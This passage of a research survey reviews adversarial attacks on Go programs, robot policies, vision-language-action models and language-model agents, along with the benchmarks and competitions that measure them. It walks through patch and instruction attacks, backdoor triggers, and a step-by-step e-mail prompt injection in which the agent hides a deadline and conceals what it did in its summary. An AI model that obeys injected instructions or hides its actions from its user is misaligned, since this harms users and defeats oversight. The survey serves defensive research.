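People can use the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary transferred poorly to two other strong programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but human players have used the ring strategy to beat both.

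### Defences for Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added a small share of training games that started from ring positions. Soon afterward, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a retrained network, even when it used only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested two other defences as well as later versions of this one. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining the program. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional design, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods.

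| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
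| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did have some effect. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had still worked well against more search. Attackers also needed more computation than before, but still much less than the defender had used. Training that same attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

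This is strong evidence that playing very well on average does not make a program robust. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, since the attacker can only make legal moves and the program trains against an opponent from the start. People can also teach beginners to avoid the ring trap, yet the programs kept losing to small variations of it. Still, the programs tested all learned through similar forms of self-play, so the weakness may come from that method. Tseng and colleagues suggest training programs against a varied population of opponents.

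### Policies that imitate demonstrations

Many robot policies learn without rewards, for example through behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions that people took in recorded demonstrations. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five behaviour-cloning algorithms on three simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drink can to another bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square).

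Each attack used one universal perturbation, computed in advance and added to every image from the robot's two cameras. It could change each pixel value by up to 1/16 of the brightness range. The table shows the share of successful runs before and after the attack. The attacker had full access to the policy, and each figure is based on 150 runs.

| Algorithm | How it chooses a movement | Lift | Can | Square |
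|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | Predicts it directly | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | Also uses earlier observations | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | Scores many candidates and takes the best | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | Refines random noise in steps | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | Combines learned movement codes | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

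Kalra and colleagues report that average success fell by at least 65% on every task. The average drop was 65% on Lift, where LSTM-GMM failed completely and IBC's success fell only slightly, and about 98% on the two harder tasks. IBC looks robust on Lift, but it could hardly do the other tasks even without an attack, so its robustness can't be judged from them.

They also applied perturbations made for one algorithm to policies trained with another. The largest reported falls were 88% on Lift, 99% on Can and 100% on Square. The Lift figure is misleading because it comes from LSTM-GMM, which dropped to 11% under the perturbation but also dropped to 41% under random noise of the same maximum size. The other four algorithms lost little or nothing on Lift when the perturbation came from a different algorithm.

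On the harder tasks, perturbations made for one algorithm also worked against others, but unevenly. A perturbation made for Diffusion Policy reduced Vanilla BC's success rate to 1% on Can, compared with 72% under random noise, and VQ-BET's to 22% on Square, compared with 68%. Perturbations made for other algorithms left Diffusion Policy at 87% or more on Square. All five algorithms use the same type of image encoder, which may explain some of the transfer, but Kalra and colleagues did not test this. An attacker would need access to the camera feed to add these perturbations.

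### Training for the worst case

A common way to toughen a policy is to vary its training conditions. In domain randomisation, the simulator picks friction, mass or sensor noise at random for each episode. Adversarial training instead looks for the conditions that hurt the policy most:

maximise over π the minimum over φ in Φ of E[total reward]

where π is the policy, φ is one possible disturbance and Φ is the set of disturbances allowed.

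The two methods can favour different policies. Suppose that 5% of floors are slippery. Policy A succeeds 99% of the time on ordinary floors and 20% on slippery ones, while policy B succeeds 90% and 85% of the time. A has the better average (95% against 90%), so randomisation favours it, but B is far better in the worst case.

Φ is difficult to choose. If it is too narrow, the policy encounters disturbances that it was never trained on, but if it is too wide, training includes absurd situations and the policy performs poorly in ordinary ones. Schott and colleagues note that, in the extreme, the policy chooses every action with equal probability.

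A second network usually learns to play the attacker, so the policy trains only against attacks that this network finds. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attacker used 18 times as much computation as the defender, which limited how many attacks the program could learn from. Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee, but only for small changes to what the policy observes.

### What a simulator leaves out

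A simulator lets researchers restart from exactly the same state, change one thing and measure the difference. Gleave and colleagues could play 1,000 episodes for each pair of opponents, and falls did no damage. Simulation is therefore a good way to find worst cases and compare attacks fairly. For Go, there is hardly any gap between simulation and real use, because the program plays the same game on a public server as in the laboratory.

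The gap between simulation and reality is larger for robots. Grasping or inserting an object depends on friction, mass and contact forces, and their simulated values differ from the real ones. A real gripper might hold a badly aimed nut that slips in the simulator, or drop one that the simulated gripper holds. A simulated failure rate could therefore be too high or too low.

A simulator that leaves out delay may make a robot look more stable than it is. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres before it responds to a command that arrives a tenth of a second late. Delay also hinders an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each frame, since the perturbation has to be ready before the frame reaches the policy. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is computed in advance.

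Real robots may also have a separate safety layer, such as a force limit, an emergency stop or a shield that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Neither Gleave and colleagues nor Kalra and colleagues report testing one. Such a layer could prevent a collision after the policy fails, but it would not make the robot finish its task. An attacker who only wants the robot to stand still might trigger the emergency stop.

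## Trials on robots run by vision-language-action models

A robot run by a vision-language-action model takes its task from a spoken or written instruction and its view of the scene from a camera. An attacker may be able to alter either input, so there are more ways to attack these robots than the simulated policies above. Researchers have tested many of these attacks only in simulation, but in 2026 two teams reported hundreds of trials on real robots.

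### From an instruction to a movement

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe three components that these models commonly share:

1. A visual encoder divides the camera image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, p₁ to p_N.
2. A language encoder turns each token of the instruction into a list of the same length, w₁ to w_M.
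3. A large vision-language model processes all these lists together and outputs an action, A.

In symbols:

A = f(p₁, …, p_N, w₁, …, w_M)

Each OpenVLA action has seven parts. Three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. OpenVLA outputs each part as one of 256 tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Another widely tested model, π0, outputs continuous values instead. With both models, the robot moves, the camera records a new image, and the cycle repeats.

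An attacker can interfere with this cycle by placing a pattern or text in the camera's view, altering the video before it reaches the model, or changing the instruction. Someone with no technical skill can also interfere by moving furniture or switching off a light.

### Patch attacks with less and less access

Most patch attacks on these models use LIBERO, a simulator benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Its four groups of ten tasks test spatial relations, objects, goals and long sequences of actions.

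In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang and colleagues used full access to the model to optimise a small, colourful patch. They tried three objectives:

- The action discrepancy attack pushes the action tokens as far as possible from the correct ones. If the correct token is number 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, the attack aims for 255.
- The position-aware attack considers only the three numbers that move the gripper and pushes them away from the intended direction.
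- The targeted attack steers the arm's path towards one that the attacker has chosen.

Success on the simulated tasks fell by up to 100%. Wang and colleagues also report that the patch works in physical settings.

Xu and colleagues repeated the two untargeted attacks on OpenVLA with a patch covering about 5% of the image. They ran each of the 40 LIBERO tasks 50 times per test and averaged the results of three tests. On average, 97% of runs failed under either attack, compared with 25% without a patch and 47% with a patch of random noise. The random patch therefore raised the failure rate by 22 percentage points, and optimising the patch added another 50.

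Their own attack needs only the parameters of the two encoders. It tries to make the encoder's output for each square of the image as different as possible from its output without the patch. It also tries to disturb the match between image and instruction, measured by

average over i and j of | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

where p′ᵢ is the encoder's output with the patch in view and cos is a measure of similarity between two lists. If the square that shows a bowl has a similarity of 0.6 to the word "bowl" and the patch lowers this to 0.1, that pair contributes 0.5 to the average. The attack never calculates which movement will result.

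The table gives the share of runs that failed, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| Model | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π0 | 2 | 15% | 19% | 46% |

The models with a second camera, mounted on the wrist, resisted the attacks better. A second view may help, but the three models also differ in design and training. The test was also artificial because Xu and colleagues inserted a separate patch into each camera's image. With a printed patch, both cameras would see the same patch from different angles.

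The optimised patches looked somewhat like robot arms. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because the arm is visible in nearly every training image from a fixed camera. That would help explain why π0, which trained with wrist images from the start, was the most robust.

The attack needs only the encoders, but this is a limited advantage against OpenVLA because its developers published the whole model. The attack would matter more against a robot whose model is private but built on a public encoder, provided that the developers had not changed the encoder during training.

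Xu and colleagues defended OpenVLA by retraining its visual encoder to match, on images with a patch, the original encoder's output on the same images without one. This reduced the average failure rate under their attack from 100% to 66% and raised the failure rate without a patch by less than two percentage points. Under the action discrepancy attack, 78% of runs still failed.

An attacker with no access to the target has to rely on transfer. *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a paper by Lu, Yu and colleagues at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, describes a patch designed to transfer. Their program adds invisible changes to each training image to counteract the patch, then improves the patch until it works despite them. Other terms in the loss train the patch to draw the model's attention away from the instruction and toward the patch, and to make the image appear not to match the instruction.

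Lu and colleagues report that one patch works consistently across different models, tasks and viewpoints, including in physical runs. This is the most worrying of the three claims for a robot's operator, because an attacker would not need to know which model controls the robot. How worrying it is depends on how often the robot fails with a harmless patch of the same size.

### Instructions, printed words and hidden triggers

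Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, adapted the gradient-guided text search used in some jailbreaks to make a robot perform movements chosen by the attacker. According to *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark submitted anonymously to a 2026 conference, one piece of text at the start of a run could give the attacker full control of the robot's actions for a long period. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, add that text optimised on one model could also work on others.

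An ordinary jailbreak aims to get forbidden content from a chatbot, whereas an attack on a robot only needs text that makes a particular movement likely. That movement may be harmless in one room and dangerous in another. The text need not contain a harmful request, so a filter that looks for such requests could miss it.

A model may also refuse a request in words and still carry it out. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes this mismatch in robots that use a language model to talk and plan. The reply and the commands to the robot are separate outputs, and a model can learn to refuse in one without learning to refuse in the other. Someone who checks only the reply would then wrongly record a safe result. OpenVLA outputs only movements, so it cannot refuse in words.

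Yan and colleagues tested how changes to the instructions affected OpenVLA on the LIBERO benchmark. Wording found by an unrestricted gradient search made 79% of runs fail. Replacing an object's name with a vague phrase such as "that one" made 74% fail, and changing or removing details such as colour and size made 56% fail. The percentages match fractions of 42, 30 and 24, so they probably come from a few dozen runs per group of tasks.

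Some of these edits change the correct answer, as some word swaps in film reviews do. If an edit changes "red bowl" to "blue bowl", the robot is not wrong to leave the red bowl where it is. The result still matters to someone whose instruction an attacker has altered, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the instruction it received.

*VLA-RISK* covers visual and instruction attacks in 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes: 1,600 of simple object handling, 384 that require some reasoning about the request, and 1,800 of driving. In the visual attacks, a program overlays misleading words on the camera image, such as "bottle" on a cup. In the instruction attacks, changing a few words makes the request impossible, such as one to move a drawer upwards.

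On simple tasks, misleading labels on objects reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 72.5% to 31.0%. On reasoning tasks, the rate fell less, from 78.1% to 62.5%. The program placed the words directly on the image, so the test did not include a printer, changing light or a camera.

*VLA-RISK* reports that instruction attacks are more damaging, with an average success rate of 64% against 39% for visual attacks. The comparison doesn't hold, because the two percentages measure opposite things. If S₀ is the robot's success rate before the attack and S₁ is its success rate afterwards, the benchmark calculates

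visual attack success = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀

instruction attack success = S₁ / S₀

A visual attack therefore scores highly when the robot fails, while an instruction attack scores highly when the robot acts as if the instruction made sense. In one group of tasks, impossible instructions reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 82% to 71%. The benchmark's formula for instruction attacks scores this as an 87% success for the attack, but its formula for visual attacks would give 13%.

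Carrying on can be a fault if the robot should stop and ask. But when someone asks for the "red blue cup" and there is only one cup on the table, handing it over seems sensible.

In the driving episodes, a model called OpenEMMA predicted a path from recorded images but did not drive a car. False labels increased the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths from 1.09 to 1.69 metres. Because the next image did not depend on the prediction, the test could not show whether a car would have recovered or drifted further off course.

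An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a vision-language-action model during training, an attack that *BadVLA* (2025) studies. *VLA-RISK* describes that work as showing that hidden triggers can systematically control what the robot does later. A comparison in *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists no physical robot experiments for *BadVLA*, so the evidence does not yet extend to hardware.

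### Navigation under changed lighting

A robot that follows directions through a building also relies on its camera, and lighting affects everything the camera sees. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) attacked two navigation models, SPOC and FLaRe, in simulation by controlling a single light. They tested three kinds of task over 576 episodes.

In the static attack, a program runs the same episode with the light slightly brighter and slightly darker, then usually keeps the setting that leaves the robot further from its goal. Errors near the end of the route count more, because the robot has less time to correct them. In the dynamic attack, the program predicts the robot's next move with the light on and with it off, and switches the light if that would turn the robot further away from its goal.

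Li and colleagues report that both attacks significantly increased failures. They first ran SPOC for 200 episodes while varying the brightness over 21 levels. Its success rate rose and fell irregularly, and the best and worst levels differed by nearly ten percentage points. Some of that gap may be due to chance. If each level had its own sample of 200 episodes and the true success rate was always 50%, the measured rate at each level would typically be off by about 3.5 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of the 21 rates would be larger than that.

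The static search also stops as soon as the robot fails, so a random failure can look like an effect of the light. If a robot fails at random in 10% of runs, ten attempts will include at least one failure 65% of the time, even if the light has no effect. A fair control would therefore repeat each episode the same number of times without changing the light.

The attack works without access to the model's parameters, but it requires the robot's exact position and heading and the ability to restart the episode. A visitor who can only switch the lights on or off would have neither. Ordinary changes in lighting might cause some of the same failures without an attacker, which is the more practical concern.

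### Surgical tasks on a real robot

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 620 trials on a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot. None of the trials involved patients or living tissue. In one task, the robot picked a piece of foam off a soft, flesh-like model and put it in a container, as if removing dead tissue from a wound. In the other, it pushed a needle through a model of a raised wound.

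The researchers trained three policies on recorded demonstrations, 80 for the foam task and 100 for the needle task. Only π0 is a vision-language-action model. The other two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, use camera images and the arm's joint positions but take no language instruction. The attacker could alter the video while it crossed a network, as might happen if a surgeon supervised the robot from another city. The attacker also had access to the policy's parameters and, for some attacks, its training data.

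Jin and colleagues tested three ways of changing the video:

- A fixed perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image.
- Projected gradient descent, which computes a new perturbation for each image.
- A trained generator, a small network that quickly produces a new change for each image and learns to make it resemble a shift in brightness or contrast.

They ran each combination of policy, task and attack ten times. The table combines the results for the three policies and shows attacks meant only to disrupt the robot.

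| Change to the video | Foam task completed | Needle task completed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 30 | 18 of 30 | none |
| Random noise | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 0.1 ms |
| Fixed perturbation | 11 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0.1 ms |
| Projected gradient descent | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 84 ms to 4.8 s |
| Trained generator | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 to 18 ms |

Jin and colleagues report that success rates fell by an average of 61 percentage points across all attacks, from about 72% to 11%. Random noise had little effect, so the loss comes from the specific changes designed for the attacks and not just from lower image quality.

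The generator is the more practical of the two strongest attacks because it is fast enough for live use. Gradient descent takes almost five seconds per image, which would delay the video for Diffusion Policy. However, the generator has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image. On a scale where 1 means two images have identical structure, its images scored as low as 0.68, while those made by the other attacks scored at least 0.90.

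Jin and colleagues also tried to push one wrist joint in a chosen direction, which proved much harder than stopping the robot from finishing its task. The fixed perturbation and gradient descent barely moved the joint that way, and sometimes moved it the opposite way. The generator shifted the joint's movement by 2% to 5% per step in the foam task and by less than 1% in the needle task. Such shifts can build up over many steps, but they are far from full control of the arm.

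Nine students watched recordings of foam trials under attack and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They took 1.8 seconds on average with gradient descent, which visibly slowed the video, and 6.3 seconds with the fixed perturbation. With the generator they took 5.2 seconds, and the gripper was 43 mm from its normal path. The students knew to expect something abnormal, so a surgeon without that warning might react more slowly, though experience could also help.

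Two defences worked poorly on ACT in the foam task. JPEG compression raised successes in ten trials from 6 to 8 under the fixed perturbation and from 0 to 3 under gradient descent, but had no effect against the generator. Adversarial training reduced successes without an attack from 9 to 3, fewer than the 6 that ACT achieved under the fixed perturbation with no defence.

Attacks made without access to the policy's parameters had mixed results. On the needle task, a fixed perturbation made for ACT worked poorly on π0, but a generator trained on ACT could still disrupt π0. A generator trained on the foam task was much less effective on the needle task. Jin and colleagues describe their study as theoretical and note that surgeons do not yet use learned policies of this kind on patients.

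### Moving objects instead of changing images

In the *EnvTrap* study, the attacker only moves objects that are already in the room, without altering the camera, the model or the instruction. For example, a robot asked to clear a desk can safely remove a book that lies by itself, but if the book supports a heavy vase, the same movement makes the vase fall. The study is by a different team from the survey of attack surfaces by Liu, Guo and colleagues.

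Liu and colleagues built three versions of each scene:

- In the safe layout, the robot can complete the task without causing harm.
- In the trap layout, the usual action causes harm.
- In the control layout, the objects are also in unusual positions, but the danger is absent. The vase might stand beside the book, for example.

The benchmark has 143 scene templates in seven groups. It includes a set of scenes only if the set passed three checks. The trap had to stay stable for 30 seconds without the robot, the usual action had to cause harm only in the trap layout, and five volunteers had to find each layout plausible.

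The simulation tests covered five action policies and two world models, which predict how a scene will change. Later tests on real robots used the models OpenVLA, π0 and RDT. Each layout had 420 of these real-robot trials, 20 for each model and group.

| Result | Simulation, all seven models | Simulation, same three models | Real robots, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe layout: task completed without harm | 85.9% | 88.6% | 59.0% |
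| Trap layout: harm caused | 83.6% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| Control layout: harm caused | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The control layouts, the best part of the design, show that the robots were not failing just because the room looked strange. In simulation, the models always identified the object they had to handle, and about 86% of their actions were the same in the safe and trap layouts.

The three groups that best fit the idea of a rearranged room involve objects that support others, doors that swing into something, and obstacles in the robot's path. Four others fit less well. Two of these involve putting plastic in a hot pan or a running microwave, where the danger also depends on the materials and the heat, and two involve gripping an object too loosely or carrying it too fast. In the three best-fitting groups alone, the real robots caused harm in 152 of 180 trap trials (84%), so the less clear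 cases do not account for the result.

Liu and colleagues also built a guard, a separate vision-language model that predicts the result of each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. On the real robots, it reduced harm in trap layouts from 82.4% to 19.5%, and success in safe layouts barely changed. It was weakest with obstacles, where the robots still caused harm in 35% to 50% of trials. In a further test with two hazards designed by GPT-5 and absent from the guard's training data, harm fell from 84.2% to 24.2%, but success in safe layouts also fell, from 63.3% to 55.8%.

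### An attack or a failure to foresee consequences

The *EnvTrap* results meet the broad definition of an adversarial attack, since someone changes the input on purpose to make the model fail. Most other attacks change the network's answer when the correct answer is still the same, as when an attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of a panda. In *EnvTrap*, putting a vase on the book changes the correct action, and the robot fails because it still does what it would have done without the vase.

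The robots are insensitive to a change that matters, like the question-answering systems that ignored the difference between ABC and NBC. Training an encoder to ignore patches would not teach a robot to detect what the book supports, and it could make the robot less safe if the encoder learned to ignore the vase, so this failure needs a different defence.

The attacker also doesn't have to search for a weakness in a particular model, because physics determines whether the vase will fall. Someone tidying up could create the same hazard by accident. Ten volunteers judged whether the proposed action was dangerous in 30 of the scenes, with about 96% accuracy. Their result is not directly comparable with the robots' because the volunteers knew they were judging danger, while the robots were only told to complete a task.

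This seems best described as an exploitable failure to foresee consequences. Liu and colleagues caution that behaviour alone cannot distinguish poor prediction from errors in perception or movement. Whether the failure is labelled an attack matters for counting attacks but less for safety, because the vase breaks whether or not anyone intended it.

### Simulators, real robots and harm

In *EnvTrap*, the average rate of harm was nearly the same on real robots as in the simulator, although the real robots were much worse at their ordinary tasks. Harm may have stayed high because pulling out a supporting book takes only part of the skill needed to finish clearing a desk. Individual models changed more than the average, with harm falling from 93% to 81% for π0 and rising from 79% to 87% for RDT. Each real-world group also used only one task, so the similar averages are encouraging but don't prove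 that the simulator predicts real harm well.

Attacks on images may lose more strength on physical robots. In a simulated task of moving a can, Kalra and colleagues used a fixed perturbation to reduce Diffusion Policy's success rate from 97% to zero. On the surgical robot, a fixed perturbation reduced the same type of policy's success rate from 90% to 50% in the foam task and from 70% to 30% in the needle task. The tasks and training also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the use of a simulator. Perturbations computed separately for each image still made Diffusion Policy fail in every surgical trial.

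The studies also mean different things by failure. In LIBERO, a run fails if the robot doesn't finish within a set number of steps. An arm that freezes counts the same as one that smashes a plate. *EnvTrap* counts harmful outcomes such as falls, spills and collisions, even if the robot completes its task. Two separate rates make the difference clear:

task failure rate = (runs in which the robot does not finish the task) / N

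harm rate = (runs in which the robot causes damage or injury) / N

If 80 of 100 attacked runs fail because the arm stops in mid-air, and the robot finishes the other 20 but breaks something in five of them, the task failure rate is 80% and the harm rate is 5%. A second attack might cause harm in half the runs while the robot still completes every task. Its task failure rate, the measure used with LIBERO, would be 0%.

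The surgical trials fall between the two. Jin and colleagues measured whether the robot finished the task, but they also describe abrupt overshoots and snapped needles, which could injure a patient. They do not report how often these happened, so the drop in success from 72% to 11% does not show how likely injury is.

A guard that blocks dangerous actions can lower the harm rate while raising the task failure rate. For a robot clearing a desk, this is usually a good trade-off. But a surgical robot that stops with a needle halfway through tissue still leaves the patient in danger, and someone has to take over.

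## Attack tests of language models and their agents

A successful attack on a text classifier makes it give a wrong label, while one on an assistant built on a large language model makes it follow an instruction that it should have refused or ignored. This failure is more serious in an agent, a language model connected to tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a code editor, because an agent can act on the instruction.

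A word-substitution attack has to preserve the text's original meaning, but someone attacking an assistant can usually write anything. Their main limits are which text they control and how many times they can try.

### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants forbidden content such as malicious code.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is again the user but wants to override a rule that a business has set for its product. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes an agent that works as a medical clerk. The agent may look up only the current user's records, and the attacker tries to get another patient's. The same request could be legitimate if it came from a doctor, so the agent has to consider who is asking.

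In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in a web page, a file or a tool's output and waits for an agent to read it. The user plays no part in the attack and is often the victim. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that such text could compromise whole applications built on language models, according to *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026).

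Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, and some tests count them together.

### One injection, step by step

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe an attack on an assistant that manages e-mail. In outline, it works like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages.
2. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the contents of the inbox. One message is about a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing but comes from the attacker and contains an instruction addressed to the assistant.
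3. The assistant treats that instruction as if it had authority and marks the deadline message as read.
4. It then writes a normal-looking summary that leaves out the deadline.

The user sees only the summary and may miss the deadline. The user could learn what happened from a log of the assistant's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are often too long for people to check. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply.

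The injected instruction, like the printed sign about parcels, would probably get past a filter for dangerous content, because marking a message as read is an ordinary action.

In this test, the attacker could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action to trigger. A real attacker would first have to learn or guess that the deadline message existed, but could then send several messages and adapt to the results. The test allowed the agent only one turn.

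### Why models obey

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved e-mails as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, but nothing in the sequence forces the model to treat a sentence in an e-mail as information rather than an instruction. The model has to learn this distinction in training, and it can make mistakes.

Jain and colleagues argue that the ability to follow instructions makes these models both useful and vulnerable. Developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because a user may ask an agent to work through a to-do list, and the agent then has to follow the list.

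The competitions described below give some support to this explanation. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, and the most successful was text that imitated the model's own reasoning. But it worked in only 4.3% of attempts, and the organisers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models.

For jailbreaks, *Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) proposes two causes:

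- **Competing objectives.** Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions, and also to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request in which these aims conflict, for example by adding harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer that are hard to follow while refusing.
- **Mismatched generalisation.** A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

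The second cause resembles the failure of translation systems that had learned to handle keyboard typos but not natural misspellings. It also suggests that a more capable model could be more vulnerable because it understands more kinds of input, unless its safety training expands to match.

Both causes are plausible, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a hypothesis and notes that researchers still do not fully understand why safeguards fail. They also explain jailbreaks better than indirect injections. The e-mail assistant would readily mark a message as read for its user, but it failed to recognise that the sender had no right to ask for this.

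### Automated search

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested models by having a program search for attacks. Jaiswal and colleagues report that these attacks worked on many kinds of request and on models with different designs.

Developers now use automated attackers in their own tests. Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with a program that tries and combines injection techniques already known to work. Anthropic says the program had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt between attempts. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

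GPT-Red is an OpenAI language model that attacks other models to find their weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct injections and 99.79% of its indirect injections, the latter up from 96.23%. The failure rate on indirect injections therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so these figures partly measure how well Astra learned to resist that particular attacker. The Go programs described earlier learned to withstand the attackers they trained against but still lost to new ones. OpenAI addressed this problem in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the fixed prompts from a second attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

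### Two public competitions

People may find attacks that a program misses. Gray Swan and AISI ran a competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues ran a smaller one that covered only indirect injections and required attacks to make the agent hide what it had done.

| | 2025 competition | Competition reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
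| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

In 2025, participants made every model break its rules in every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 12.7%. This is much higher than the 3.4% in the table because it is the number of successes per user session, and one session can contain many attempts.

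Counted this way, 27.1% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 5.7% of direct ones. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. This suggests that attacks worked much better in text from a tool than in text from a user. However, the comparison is not controlled. The published examples label each scenario as direct or indirect, so the two rates probably come from different tasks.

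The rates also depend on how success is judged. In 2025, an automated system made the first judgement, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had little reason to appeal decisions in their favour, so the experts were probably more likely to correct wrongly rejected attacks than wrongly accepted ones.

Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action and, in most scenarios, a second judge to score its reply. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often the models obeyed, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment test.

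Participants never succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the final results. This looks like progress since 2025, when every model failed in every scenario, but participants made only about 320 attempts per scenario on Opus 4.5, compared with an average of about 1,900 for each model in each scenario in 2025.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for resisting attacks than its general ability.

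They then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the most resistant model may therefore find the others easy to beat. However, only 44 of the retested attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, and participants could reuse ideas from one model on another.

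One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone with little skill could reuse such attacks, just as they could reuse the universal phrases that misled older text classifiers.

### Fixed benchmarks

A competition is expensive to repeat for each new model, so researchers also run a fixed set of attacks on many models. Gray Swan and AISI selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition for their Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and tested 19 models on it. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one query per scenario, and most models did so in close to 100% with ten queries.

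These rates are much higher than the competition's because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. They show how often a model fails against effective attacks, not how often a typical attempt succeeds.

A benchmark can also favour a weak model. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (Onitiju and Vakilinia, 2026) tested five mostly older models with 2,000 prompts each. Attacks succeeded least often against LLaMA-2-70B, at 11.9%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 29.8%. Some prompts disguise the request with an encoding or unusual characters, and a model that cannot decode the request cannot comply with it. Part of LLaMA's apparent resistance may therefore be a lack of ability. Most of the prompts were variations on jailbreaks already circulating online, so the test gives little information about new attacks.

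The rules for scoring replies also affect the results of these tests. Jaiswal and colleagues tested ten small open models and counted a refusal followed by some harmful help as a successful attack. They counted an empty reply as resistance, although a model that often returned nothing would be useless as an assistant.

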